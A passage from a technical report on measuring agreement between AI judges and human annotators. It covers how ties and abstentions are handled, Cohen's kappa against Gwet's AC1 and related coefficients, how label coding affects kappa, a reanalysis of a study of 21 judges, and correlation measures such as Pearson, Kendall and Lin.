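Dropping ties removes 484 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. The two agreed on 85% of the comparisons that remain and, as estimated from the rounded percentages, on roughly a third of those removed.

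Many of GPT-4's ties were pairs on which its verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped, rather than pairs it judged equal. Such reversals are concentrated among close pairs. In a separate test, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Dropping ties therefore leaves an easier set of pairs and hides many verdicts that depended on the order of the answers.

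This can make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one, as happened with votes from the public Chatbot Arena website:

| Judge | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties dropped | Votes left after dropping ties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 and Claude by ten points or more when ties are counted, but by only three or four when they are dropped. Dropping ties leaves GPT-3.5 and Claude with about half of their votes and GPT-4 with nearly two thirds. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the weaker judges also perform well when they pick a winner. That is reasonable, but it is little help to someone who needs a verdict on every pair.

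Dropping ties makes sense when a researcher will use the judge's verdict only where it picks one response over the other, for example to select clear pairs for training. Counting ties is better when a tie is informative, as when a developer wants to know whether a cheaper model is as good as an expensive one.

### Tie calibration

Counting ties puts judges that produce scores at a disadvantage. If a reward model gives one answer 3.217 and the other 3.214, the scores are in effect equal, but the rule "higher score wins" turns the difference into a preference. Two scores are almost never exactly equal, so the judge loses a point almost every time a person declares a tie.

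Machine translation researchers met the same difficulty with metrics that automatically score translations. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) compared such metrics with expert translators' error scores. Good translations often have no errors, so the experts gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of English–German translations. Two metrics built to predict precise scores gave ties on about 1% of those pairs, while one that prompted GPT-4 for a score gave ties on 70%.

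The field's usual statistic was Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs a metric ranks in the same order as people, minus those it ranks in the opposite order. None of the existing versions rewarded a metric for correctly predicting a tie. In an example from the paper, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 15 pairs, the first metric gets 14 right, including all six ties, while the second gets only nine right because it misses every tie. Yet the versions of tau that ignore human ties give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78.

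Ignoring ties also meant that a metric could raise its correlation by giving tied scores. Organisers of a yearly competition computed the correlation separately for each source sentence and averaged the results. If a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, the correlation was undefined and the sentence was left out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one leading metric's scores to a few values, which removed many sentences from the average, mostly difficult ones. The metric's average correlation rose sharply, though rounding had only made its scores less precise.

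Their remedy is to count every pair, with a correct tie worth as much as a correct ranking:

pairwise accuracy = (correctly ranked pairs + correctly predicted ties) / all pairs

This is raw agreement with three verdicts. An added step called tie calibration is meant to be fair to metrics that rarely give ties. For each metric, it picks the cut-off that gives the highest pairwise accuracy and treats any two scores closer than that as equal. The following example applies the idea to a reward model and six preference pairs.

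| First score minus second | Annotator's verdict | Cut-off 0 | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 1 |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| +2.1 | first | match | match | match |
| +0.2 | tie | miss | match | match |
| −0.1 | tie | miss | match | match |
| −1.5 | second | match | match | match |
| +0.4 | second | miss | miss | miss |
| −0.9 | second | match | match | miss |
| **Raw agreement** | | **3 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

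A cut-off of 0.3 recovers both ties. A cut-off of 1 is too wide because it turns a correct preference into a tie. The procedure picks the cut-off that performs best on the pairs it is given, so part of the improvement may be luck. Researchers should therefore choose the cut-off on one set of pairs and report the agreement on another. Tie calibration needs scores, so it cannot be used with a prompted judge that answers only "first", "second" or "tie".

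### Judges that use ties differently

Prompted judges differ greatly in how often they declare ties, even with identical instructions. Ai and colleagues told all their judges to choose a tie when they were uncertain or the difference was minor. The table compares two of these judges on the question of which version better preserved the usefulness of the original answer. The tie rates cover the whole dataset, and the agreement figures cover the test set.

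| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Declares a tie, labelled advertisements | 0.8% | 69.9% |
| Matches the annotator, labelled advertisements | 39.3% | 38.4% |
| Declares a tie, unlabelled advertisements | 3.0% | 91.1% |
| Matches the annotator, unlabelled advertisements | 38.5% | 36.1% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro have similar raw agreement with people, both only a few points above the 33% expected from random guessing, but they err in almost opposite ways. GPT-5.4 tends to pick a winner where people had no preference, while Gemini-3.1-Pro tends to call a tie where people had one. If the researchers had dropped ties, they would have tested GPT-5.4 on nearly all the pairs where people had a preference, but Gemini-3.1-Pro on only a minority of them.

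Deutsch and colleagues define two further rates that show the difference. Tie recall is the share of human ties that the judge also calls ties, and tie precision is the share of the judge's ties that people also call ties. Across all six questions with labelled advertisements, tie recall was 3.6% for GPT-5.4 and 26.5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

A judge can learn how people use ties. On unlabelled advertisements, training raised Qwen3-8B's tie recall from 22.3% to 52.5% and its raw agreement from 36.5% to 55.8%. The model also became much better at identifying when people preferred the first version, so ties explain only part of the gain in agreement.

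### Abstentions

Some prompts let a judge answer "cannot assess" when it lacks the information to decide. Such an abstention differs from a tie, which is a verdict that two answers are equally good. Human annotators abstain too, but Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that they often do so because they find the criterion ambiguous, whereas a judge typically abstains because the answer contains too little evidence.

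In one example, a person and a judge each decide whether 100 answers meet a criterion. The person's verdicts are in the rows and the judge's are in the columns.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person: met | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Person: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Person: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

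Researchers can compute raw agreement from this table in three ways:

- **Exclude abstentions.** Both sides gave a definite verdict on 30 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 70 answers and matched on 30 + 20 = 50, so agreement is 50/70 = 0.71.
- **Recode abstentions as "not met".** The two sides now match on 30 answers that both call met. They also match on 20 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 40 that both call either "not met" or "cannot assess". Agreement is 70/100 = 0.70.
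- **Keep abstentions as a third class.** The matches are the 30, 20 and 10 on the diagonal, so agreement is 60/100 = 0.60.

The first two results are close only by coincidence. Exclusion measures agreement on the answers that both sides judged. This figure would equal their agreement on all 100 answers only if the abstentions were unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely when the judge abstains because its confidence is low. If both sides had been forced to decide on the other 30 answers, they might have matched on anywhere from none to all of them, so overall agreement could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

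Recoding "cannot assess" as "not met" fits a system that treats an unverified answer as a failure. For example, if a safety filter releases only answers the judge has approved, both verdicts have the same practical effect. For other uses, recoding gives an uncertain judge the same result as one that confidently rejects the answer.

Keeping abstentions as a third class is the right choice if a person will review the cases the judge cannot assess, because the judge then gets credit for identifying them. But simple agreement treats all mismatches alike, and confusing "met" with "not met" may be a much worse error than abstaining.

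A judge can also raise its agreement by abstaining more when abstentions are excluded. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy and close pairs, and the judge from the start of this section agrees with humans on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the close ones. Its raw agreement is 77.5% if it answers everything, 83.3% if it abstains on half of the close pairs, and 95% if it abstains on all of them, even though none of its verdicts have improved. Rao and Callison-Burch want coverage reported next to any such figure, which here would show a drop from 100% to 75% and then to 50%.

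## Cohen's kappa and other chance-corrected coefficients

Some of the agreement between a judge and people would arise even if the judge guessed. Chance-corrected coefficients rescale raw agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The common ones share a formula:

coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The coefficients define chance agreement differently, so when labels are skewed, the same verdicts can give a value below 0 with one coefficient and 0.89 with another.

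### Deriving kappa

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, proposed kappa in 1960. Its chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept their own label rates but their verdicts were unrelated. Suppose people prefer the first answer in a share h of the pairs, and the judge picks it in a share q. Unrelated verdicts would both be "first" in a share hq of the pairs and both be "second" in a share (1 − h)(1 − q), so:

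chance agreement = hq + (1 − h)(1 − q)

With three or more labels, we multiply the two raters' rates for each label and add up the products.

Judge One and Judge Two, from the start of this report, each agreed with people on 80 of 100 pairs. People picked the first answer in 50 pairs, Judge One in 50, and Judge Two in 60.

- Judge One: chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.
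- Judge Two: chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50, and kappa is again 0.60.

Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Both judges disagree with people on 20 pairs, where chance would produce 50, so kappa is 1 − 20/50 = 0.60.

Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance predicts. It can reach 1 only if the two raters use each label the same number of times as each other. Judge Two picks the first answer in ten more pairs than people do, so it must disagree with them on at least ten pairs, and its kappa cannot exceed 0.80.

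### Other models of guessing

Four other coefficients use the same formula as kappa but calculate chance agreement differently. In the table, m is the average of the two raters' rates for one label.

| Coefficient | How raters guess | Chance agreement with two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | Each label equally often | 1/2 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater at their own label rates | hq + (1 − h)(1 − q) |
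| Scott's pi | Both raters at the average label rates | m² + (1 − m)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for pi, with a correction for small samples | almost the same as pi |
| Gwet's AC1 | By tossing a coin, on some items only | 2m(1 − m) |

With two labels, Bennett's S equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. Medical researchers call it PABAK, for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports PABAK because it depends only on observed agreement. For the same reason, PABAK adds no information beyond raw agreement.

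Scott's pi assumes that both raters have the same underlying label rates, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains. For two labels, its chance agreement exceeds kappa's by (h − q)²/2. Judge Two has h = 0.5 and q = 0.6, so the difference is 0.005, and pi is 0.596 where kappa is 0.600. Pi is therefore slightly lower than kappa when a judge uses the labels at different rates from people. Alpha calculates chance agreement as if two labels were drawn without replacement from the pool of all labels, so it differs little from pi in datasets of a hundred pairs or more.

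Statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on the idea that raters guess only on hard items. When they guess, they choose between two labels at random, so they agree half the time. His formula estimates the share of hard items as 4m(1 − m), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when everyone uses a single label. Multiplying this share by one half gives the 2m(1 − m) in the table. For K labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives chance agreement as the sum of m(1 − m) over all labels, divided by K − 1, which never exceeds 0.5.

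For two labels, the chance agreements of pi and AC1 always add up to 1. As the labels become more skewed, pi's chance agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* therefore wrongly describes AC1's chance agreement as independent of the label rates, when it depends on them in the opposite direction from kappa's.

The difference is large when one label is rare. The next table compares Judge Two with the harm detector from the first section. In that example, people marked 5 of 100 chatbot replies as harmful, and the detector marked 5 different ones.

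| | Judge Two | Harm detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bennett's S | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Scott's pi | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Judge Two scores about 0.60 on all five coefficients. The harm detector missed every reply that people had marked, yet it scores 0.89 on AC1. Its kappa is just below zero, the value for chance agreement, because two raters who each mark 5% of replies at random would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them.

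Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement can range from 0 to 1, when it should not exceed 0.5. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, repeats this objection and prefers AC1 because it stays close to raw agreement. The 0.5 limit makes sense for raters who guess by tossing a coin, but a judge can also guess from the label rates, for instance by calling nearly every reply harmless because nearly all replies are. AC1 gives that judge a high score, so it is a poor choice when a rare label matters.

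### Why an even split hides position bias

Judge One and Judge Two have the same kappa because people preferred the first answer in exactly half of the pairs. With h = 1/2, the judge's label rate q cancels out:

chance agreement = q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2

kappa = (raw agreement − 1/2) / (1/2) = 2 × raw agreement − 1

If people prefer the first answer in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer agrees with them half the time and has a kappa of 0, the same as a judge that tosses a coin. If a judge picks the first answer slightly too often, kappa reflects the resulting errors but doesn't show that they favor the first answer.

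Randomising the order of the answers produces roughly this even split, and most careful studies do so. In those studies, kappa is raw agreement on a different scale, so reporting "a kappa of 0.60" instead of "80% agreement" adds no information about the judge.

The result extends to more labels. If people use K labels equally often, chance agreement is 1/K whatever the judge's label rates are.

### Label coding changes kappa

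"First" and "second" are only one way to name the sides of a preference pair. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains one answer from system X and one from system Y, in random order. People and a judge each prefer X in 90 pairs. They both prefer X in 85 and both prefer Y in 5, so they agree on 90. The names of the labels don't affect this raw agreement, but they do affect kappa:

| Label coding | People's label rates | Judge's label rates | Chance agreement | Kappa |
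|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First or second position | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| System X or system Y | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Chosen or rejected | 100%, 0% | 90%, 10% | 0.90 | 0 |

The position rates are what random ordering gives on average. A particular sample of 100 pairs will deviate a little from them.

Coding by position compares the judge with a guesser who knows nothing about the answers, so the judge gets credit for everything that helps it agree with people, including recognising that X is usually better.

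Coding the labels by system compares the judge with a guesser who already knows that X wins 90% of the time, so kappa measures how well the judge identifies the pairs in which people prefer Y. A judge that always picked X would also agree with people on 90 of the 100 pairs. Its kappa would still be 0.80 with labels coded by position, but 0 with labels coded by system.

When the labels are "chosen" and "rejected", the person's preferred answer is "chosen" by definition, so the human labels have no variation for the judge to predict. With h = 1, chance agreement and raw agreement both equal q, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the chosen answer. Kappa is therefore 0 for any judge that makes a mistake and undefined (0 divided by 0) for a perfect one.

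This mistake is easy to make because preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, including RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The standard software for loading the data put every chosen answer in position A. With that order, kappa was 0.000 for every judge, and the researchers had predicted that none would exceed 0.05. After they randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

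The zeros occur because chance agreement rises until it equals raw agreement. Norman and colleagues instead attribute them to a collapse in chance agreement. In their corrected results, GPT-5.4 matched 94.0% of the labels, so the even-split formula gives 2 × 0.940 − 1 = 0.880, compared with a reported kappa of 0.879. For all 21 judges, the reported kappa is within about 0.04 of the formula's value.

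Labels that name the preferred system are often very skewed. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had language models compare answers to coding problems from the perspective of different users. With the original benchmark prompts, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons against a smaller open model from a beginner's perspective and 91% from an advanced user's. Two judges who each prefer GPT-5.1 in 3% of pairs would agree on 94% of pairs even if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is therefore zero at 94% agreement if the labels name the system, but at 50% if they name the preferred answer's position and the order is random. A kappa from such a comparison is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which labels they used.

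Coding by position suits a judge that will compare answers from many systems, because a label such as "system X" would have no fixed meaning. Coding by system is better for a researcher who wants to find the prompts on which the weaker of two fixed systems wins.

### The two kappa paradoxes

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two properties of kappa that became known as its paradoxes. The better-known one is that kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if both raters use one label most of the time. For example, people and the judge agreed 90% of the time on systems X and Y, but kappa was only 0.44.

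The other paradox concerns raters with different label rates. Suppose people approve 60 of 100 answers. Judge Five approves 70 and Judge Six approves 30, and both agree with people on 60:

| | Judge Five | Judge Six |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both people and the judge approve | 45 | 25 |
| Only people approve | 15 | 35 |
| Only the judge approves | 25 | 5 |
| Neither approves | 15 | 35 |
| **Chance agreement** | **0.54** | **0.46** |
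| **Kappa** | **0.13** | **0.26** |

Judge Six's kappa is twice as high as Judge Five's, even though Judge Six approves only half as many answers as people do. Judge Six is better at distinguishing the answers, since it approves 42% of those that people approved and 12.5% of those that they rejected. Judge Five approves 75% and 62.5%, so its approval is weak evidence that people would approve. Hayes and Krippendorff object to Judge Six's higher kappa because it looks perverse if matching label rates is part of agreement. Judge Five is still the better choice for estimating the overall approval rate, because its rate is 10 points too high while Judge Six's is 30 points too low.

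Kappa is least useful when one rater uses a single label, because it is then 0 however often the two raters agree. This happens with RewardBench's chosen answers. It also happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of reports of AI harms on social media, where kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets in which one annotator chose the same label every time.

### Skewed labels in practice

Many researchers respond to a low kappa on skewed labels by reporting AC1. Kim, Yoon and colleagues did so in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a large study of peer review. They asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the published human reviews and others from AI agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and rated the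 significance of those they judged correct. Unless they rated a criticism insignificant, they also decided whether the evidence for it was sufficient.

To measure reliability, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist assess the criticisms of 27 papers. The figures below show how well the two scientists agreed.

| Question and author of the criticism | Criticisms | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
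| Correct? Human reviewer | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Correct? AI reviewer | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Sufficient evidence? Human reviewer | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Sufficient evidence? AI reviewer | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

Kim and colleagues treat the gap between kappa and AC1 as an example of the kappa paradox. They use AC1 as their main coefficient and describe agreement on correctness as "almost perfect", a label from Landis and Koch's bands for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying those bands to AC1, because the two coefficients are not comparable.

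Reconstructing the counts shows what the low kappa means. If both scientists marked the same share of the 568 human-written criticisms as incorrect, a raw agreement of 84.7% and a kappa of 0.12 imply that each marked about 55 as incorrect, and that only about 11 were marked by both. So when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

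For AI-written criticisms, the same calculation gives a confirmation rate of about 54%, compared with 14% expected by chance. The scientists therefore agreed much more often on which AI criticisms were wrong than on which human ones were. Kappa is much lower for human criticisms (0.12) than for AI criticisms (0.47), while AC1 is nearly the same for both (0.81 and 0.84).

When both raters use a label at the same rate r, kappa has a simple interpretation in terms of the confirmation rate c:

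kappa = (c − r) / (1 − r)

For the human-written criticisms, kappa is (0.205 − 0.096) / (1 − 0.096) = 0.12. Kappa is the difference between the confirmation rate and its chance value, as a fraction of the difference between 100% and that chance value. It is the same whichever of the two labels we use.

AC1's high value still fairly summarises how often two scientists reach the same verdict on a randomly chosen criticism. But it is not a reason to trust a single scientist's verdict that a human reviewer's criticism is incorrect. Average correctness across hundreds of criticisms can be more reliable than any one verdict, provided the scientists' errors do not favour one type of reviewer.

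Where a paper reports only raw agreement and AC1, a reader can often estimate kappa. If both raters have the same label rates, the chance agreements of kappa and AC1 add up to 1, so:

AC1's chance agreement = (raw agreement − AC1) / (1 − AC1)

kappa = 1 − (1 − raw agreement) / AC1's chance agreement

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports raw agreement, AC1 and kappa for two annotators who labelled 120 episodes of AI agents at work, so we can check how well the first two figures predict the third. On one criterion, raw agreement was 0.742 and AC1 was 0.595, which give an estimated kappa of 0.29, close to the reported 0.306. The estimate is too low when the two raters use a label at different rates, and rounding can distort it badly when raw agreement and AC1 are close.

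*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports raw agreement and AC1, but not kappa, for an AI reviewer that checked data analyses for serious methodological errors. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 28 of 40 analyses, with an AC1 of 0.52, which the paper calls moderate agreement. The estimated kappa is only about 0.2. The sample is small, but the low kappa suggests that the AI reviewer was not much better than chance at identifying the analyses that people rejected.

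*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a collection of labelled videos, had a second annotator recheck quality-control decisions. It reported AC1 because most decisions were "acceptable", and kappa can be low on such data even when agreement is high. Overall agreement was 91%, with an AC1 of 0.879. For surgical videos, agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782, which imply a kappa between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 if both annotators accepted equally often. The annotators may therefore have agreed that most surgical videos were acceptable but often disagreed about which ones were not.

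### Kappa as a ratio of variances

Kappa's defenders argue that a low value on skewed labels is informative. *The Dependence of Cohen's Kappa on the Prevalence Does Not Matter* (Vach, 2005) argues that kappa's dependence on prevalence follows naturally from comparing agreement with chance. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) gives kappa a precise meaning when raters are interchangeable, such as two people drawn at random from the same population.

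Her result is easy to derive for preference pairs. Let p be the item preference rate of a pair, P the mean of p across all pairs, and V its variance. Two random people both prefer the first answer with probability p² and both prefer the second with probability (1 − p)². They therefore agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). To average this over all pairs, we use the fact that the mean of p² is P² + V:

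raw agreement = 1 − 2P(1 − P) + 2V

If the two votes were unrelated, the people would agree with probability P² + (1 − P)²:

chance agreement = 1 − 2P(1 − P)

The numerator of kappa is the difference between these two, which is 2V. The denominator is 1 minus chance agreement, which is 2P(1 − P). So:

kappa = V / (P(1 − P))

P(1 − P) is the total variance of a single vote, coded as 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Kappa is the share of this variance that comes from differences between pairs. The rest comes from people disagreeing about the same pair. If everyone agrees on every pair, each pair's preference rate p is 0 or 1, and kappa is 1. If p is the same for every pair, V is 0 and so is kappa.

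Two datasets with identical raw agreement show why this matters:

| Item preference rates | P | V | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 for half of the pairs, 0.1 for the other half | 0.5 | 0.16 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 0.9 for every pair | 0.9 | 0 | 82% | 0 |

One person's vote on a pair helps to predict another person's vote on it in the first dataset but not in the second, where every pair has the same known 90% chance of a vote going to the first answer. The second dataset's kappa of 0, alongside 82% agreement, correctly reflects that a single vote carries no information about the particular pair.

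The two datasets can come from the same votes. Suppose 90% of people prefer system X's answer to system Y's on every prompt. If the labels are the systems, X or Y, every pair has a rate of 0.9 and kappa is 0. If the labels are the positions, first or second, and the order is random, half of the pairs have a rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so kappa is 0.64.

Pooling different criteria can raise kappa in the same way. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the psychosis study described earlier, reports a kappa of 0.80 between two human raters over 448 yes-or-no judgements (seven criteria for each of 64 chatbot responses). If raters usually answer "yes" to one criterion and "no" to another, the difference between the criteria adds to V, even if the raters cannot tell which responses meet either one. Part of the 0.80 may come from such differences, so a separate kappa for each criterion would better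 show whether the raters can tell which responses meet it.

In Kraemer's interpretation, kappa depends on the items as well as the raters, so the same people will have a lower kappa on a set of very similar pairs than on a varied set. The derivation also doesn't apply directly to a judge and a person, because they are not interchangeable. A judge can have its own preferences, its own label rates and much less random variation than a crowd of people. A kappa between a judge and a person still compares their agreement with chance, but we can't read it as a share of variance.

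### The study of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement seriously overstates how well judges work. Over five weeks in March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models made by nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 and, where possible, turned off or limited the reasoning that some models write before answering. The results may therefore not apply to judges that reason at length. They also measured test-retest reliability and found that some judges gave highly repeatable judgements but were biased towards one position.

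The study measures agreement on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers, including ties. JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench contains chosen and rejected answers. The study calls the gap between exact match and kappa "kappa deflation". In the table, the error rate is 1 minus the average exact match, calculated from the published results for each judge.

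| Benchmark | Pairs | Range of kappa | Average error rate | Average gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.616 to 0.898 | 8.8% | 10.2 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.271 to 0.875 | 20.9% | 23.7 points |
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.376 to 0.511 | 17.0% | 38.6 points |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues conclude that "85% agreement" on the benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels (A, B and tie), which they say raise chance agreement.

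That explanation is wrong. If people use three labels equally often, chance agreement is exactly 1/3, which is lower than the 1/2 for two balanced labels. It rises when both raters favour the same label. The general formula for the gap follows from the definition of kappa:

raw agreement − kappa = (1 − raw agreement) × chance agreement / (1 − chance agreement)

With two balanced labels, the last two terms cancel and the gap equals the error rate. This roughly fits RewardBench and JudgeBench, where the average gap is one to three points larger than the average error rate. With three balanced labels, the gap should be half the error rate. A raw agreement of 0.85 should then give a kappa of (0.85 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.78 and a gap of about 7 points. Chance agreement would have to be 0.71 to bring kappa down to 0.48.

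The likely cause is that the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues state that their exact match leaves out pairs that people called a tie, but they don't state that kappa does too, either in their definition of it or in the appendix with the full results. If kappa includes these pairs, a judge that rarely declares a tie gets almost all of them wrong, and those errors count against it in kappa but not in exact match.

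We can test this inference on GPT-4o-mini, which has an exact match of 0.809. Suppose people called 22% of the pairs a tie and split the rest evenly between A and B, while the judge never declared a tie and picked A and B equally often. Then:

- raw agreement on all pairs = 0.78 × 0.809 = 0.631
- chance agreement = 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0 = 0.39
- kappa = (0.631 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.395

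The reported kappa is 0.396. The same assumptions give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.377, close to the reported 0.376. The 22% was chosen to fit kappa, but the match with alpha is an additional check. Norman and colleagues write that kappa and alpha coincide for two raters, which is only approximately true when their label rates are the same. The difference between the two coefficients here is what we would expect if people declared ties and the judge did not.

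This is an inference. Very uneven A and B labels could also produce these values without any ties, although that would contradict the paper's description of MT-Bench as balanced. Norman and colleagues plan to release the verdicts on individual pairs, which would show which explanation is correct.

If the inference is correct, about 18 points of GPT-4o-mini's 41-point gap come from adding the ties back, which lowers raw agreement from 81% to 63%. Only the remaining 23 or 24 points come from correcting for chance. If ties were left out of both figures and A and B were balanced, kappa would be about 2 × 0.809 − 1 = 0.62 and the gap would be about 19 points.

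Ties probably affect the ranking of the judges as well. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 have nearly equal exact-match scores on MT-Bench (0.843 and 0.845), but their kappas are 0.440 and 0.486, which rank them thirteenth and third. DeepSeek's kappa and alpha are also closer together, which suggests that its label rates are more like people's, perhaps because it labels more pairs as ties.

Norman and colleagues also found that rankings change greatly between benchmarks, most of all for Llama 3.3 70B, which is fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. This drop is too large to be only noise, since the model's exact match fell from 84% to 66% while several other judges improved. Smaller changes in rank deserve less weight because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than one point on average, and a kappa of 0.60 on JudgeBench's 350 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 points.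 The paper gives no confidence intervals for kappa.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as the main measure of agreement whenever researchers validate a judge. This would have little effect on RewardBench, where random order makes kappa provide almost the same information as exact match. On MT-Bench, it would favor judges that declare ties when people do, which is useful if ties matter to the researcher. On both benchmarks, researchers should compute raw agreement and kappa on the same pairs, and treat ties the same way, before interpreting the difference between them.

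## Correlation between judge scores and human scores

Many judges score each answer, such as from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instead of picking the better of two. Exact match is a harsh test for these scores because a 4 and a 1 count as equally wrong when a person gave a 5. Researchers therefore often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores.

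### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line when we plot the judge's scores against the human scores. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Adding a constant to every judge score, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. One extreme score can change it a lot.

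Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau depend only on the order of scores, not the distances between them. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Kendall's tau, which translation researchers used in the earlier example, is the share of pairs that the judge and the person put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.8 means they order 90% of pairs the same way and 10% the opposite way.

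Suppose a person scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale. The table compares three hypothetical judges with this person. Its last column is Lin's concordance coefficient, explained below.

| Judge's scores | Exact matches | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Lin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
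| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A judge that always scores two points too high still has a correlation of 1 with the human scores on all three measures. Giving 10 to the best answer when it deserved 5 lowers Pearson's r but neither of the rank correlations, because the ranking stays the same. In the last row, the judge swaps the two worst answers, which lowers Kendall's tau more than Spearman's rho. Tau is usually the lower of the two, so a judge with a tau of 0.80 in one paper may be as good as a judge with a rho of 0.90 in another.

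### Lin's coefficient and weighted kappa

In 1989 the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed a coefficient that also penalises differences in level and spread:

Lin's coefficient = 2 × covariance / (judge's variance + human variance + (difference in means)²)

For the judge that scores two points too high, the covariance and both variances are 2 and the means differ by 2, so the coefficient is 4 / (2 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. The coefficient equals Pearson's r when the two sets of scores have the same mean and variance, and is closer to zero otherwise. The same two-point error lowers the coefficient less when the scores vary more. If the covariance and both variances were 8, the coefficient would be 16 / (8 + 8 + 4) = 0.8.

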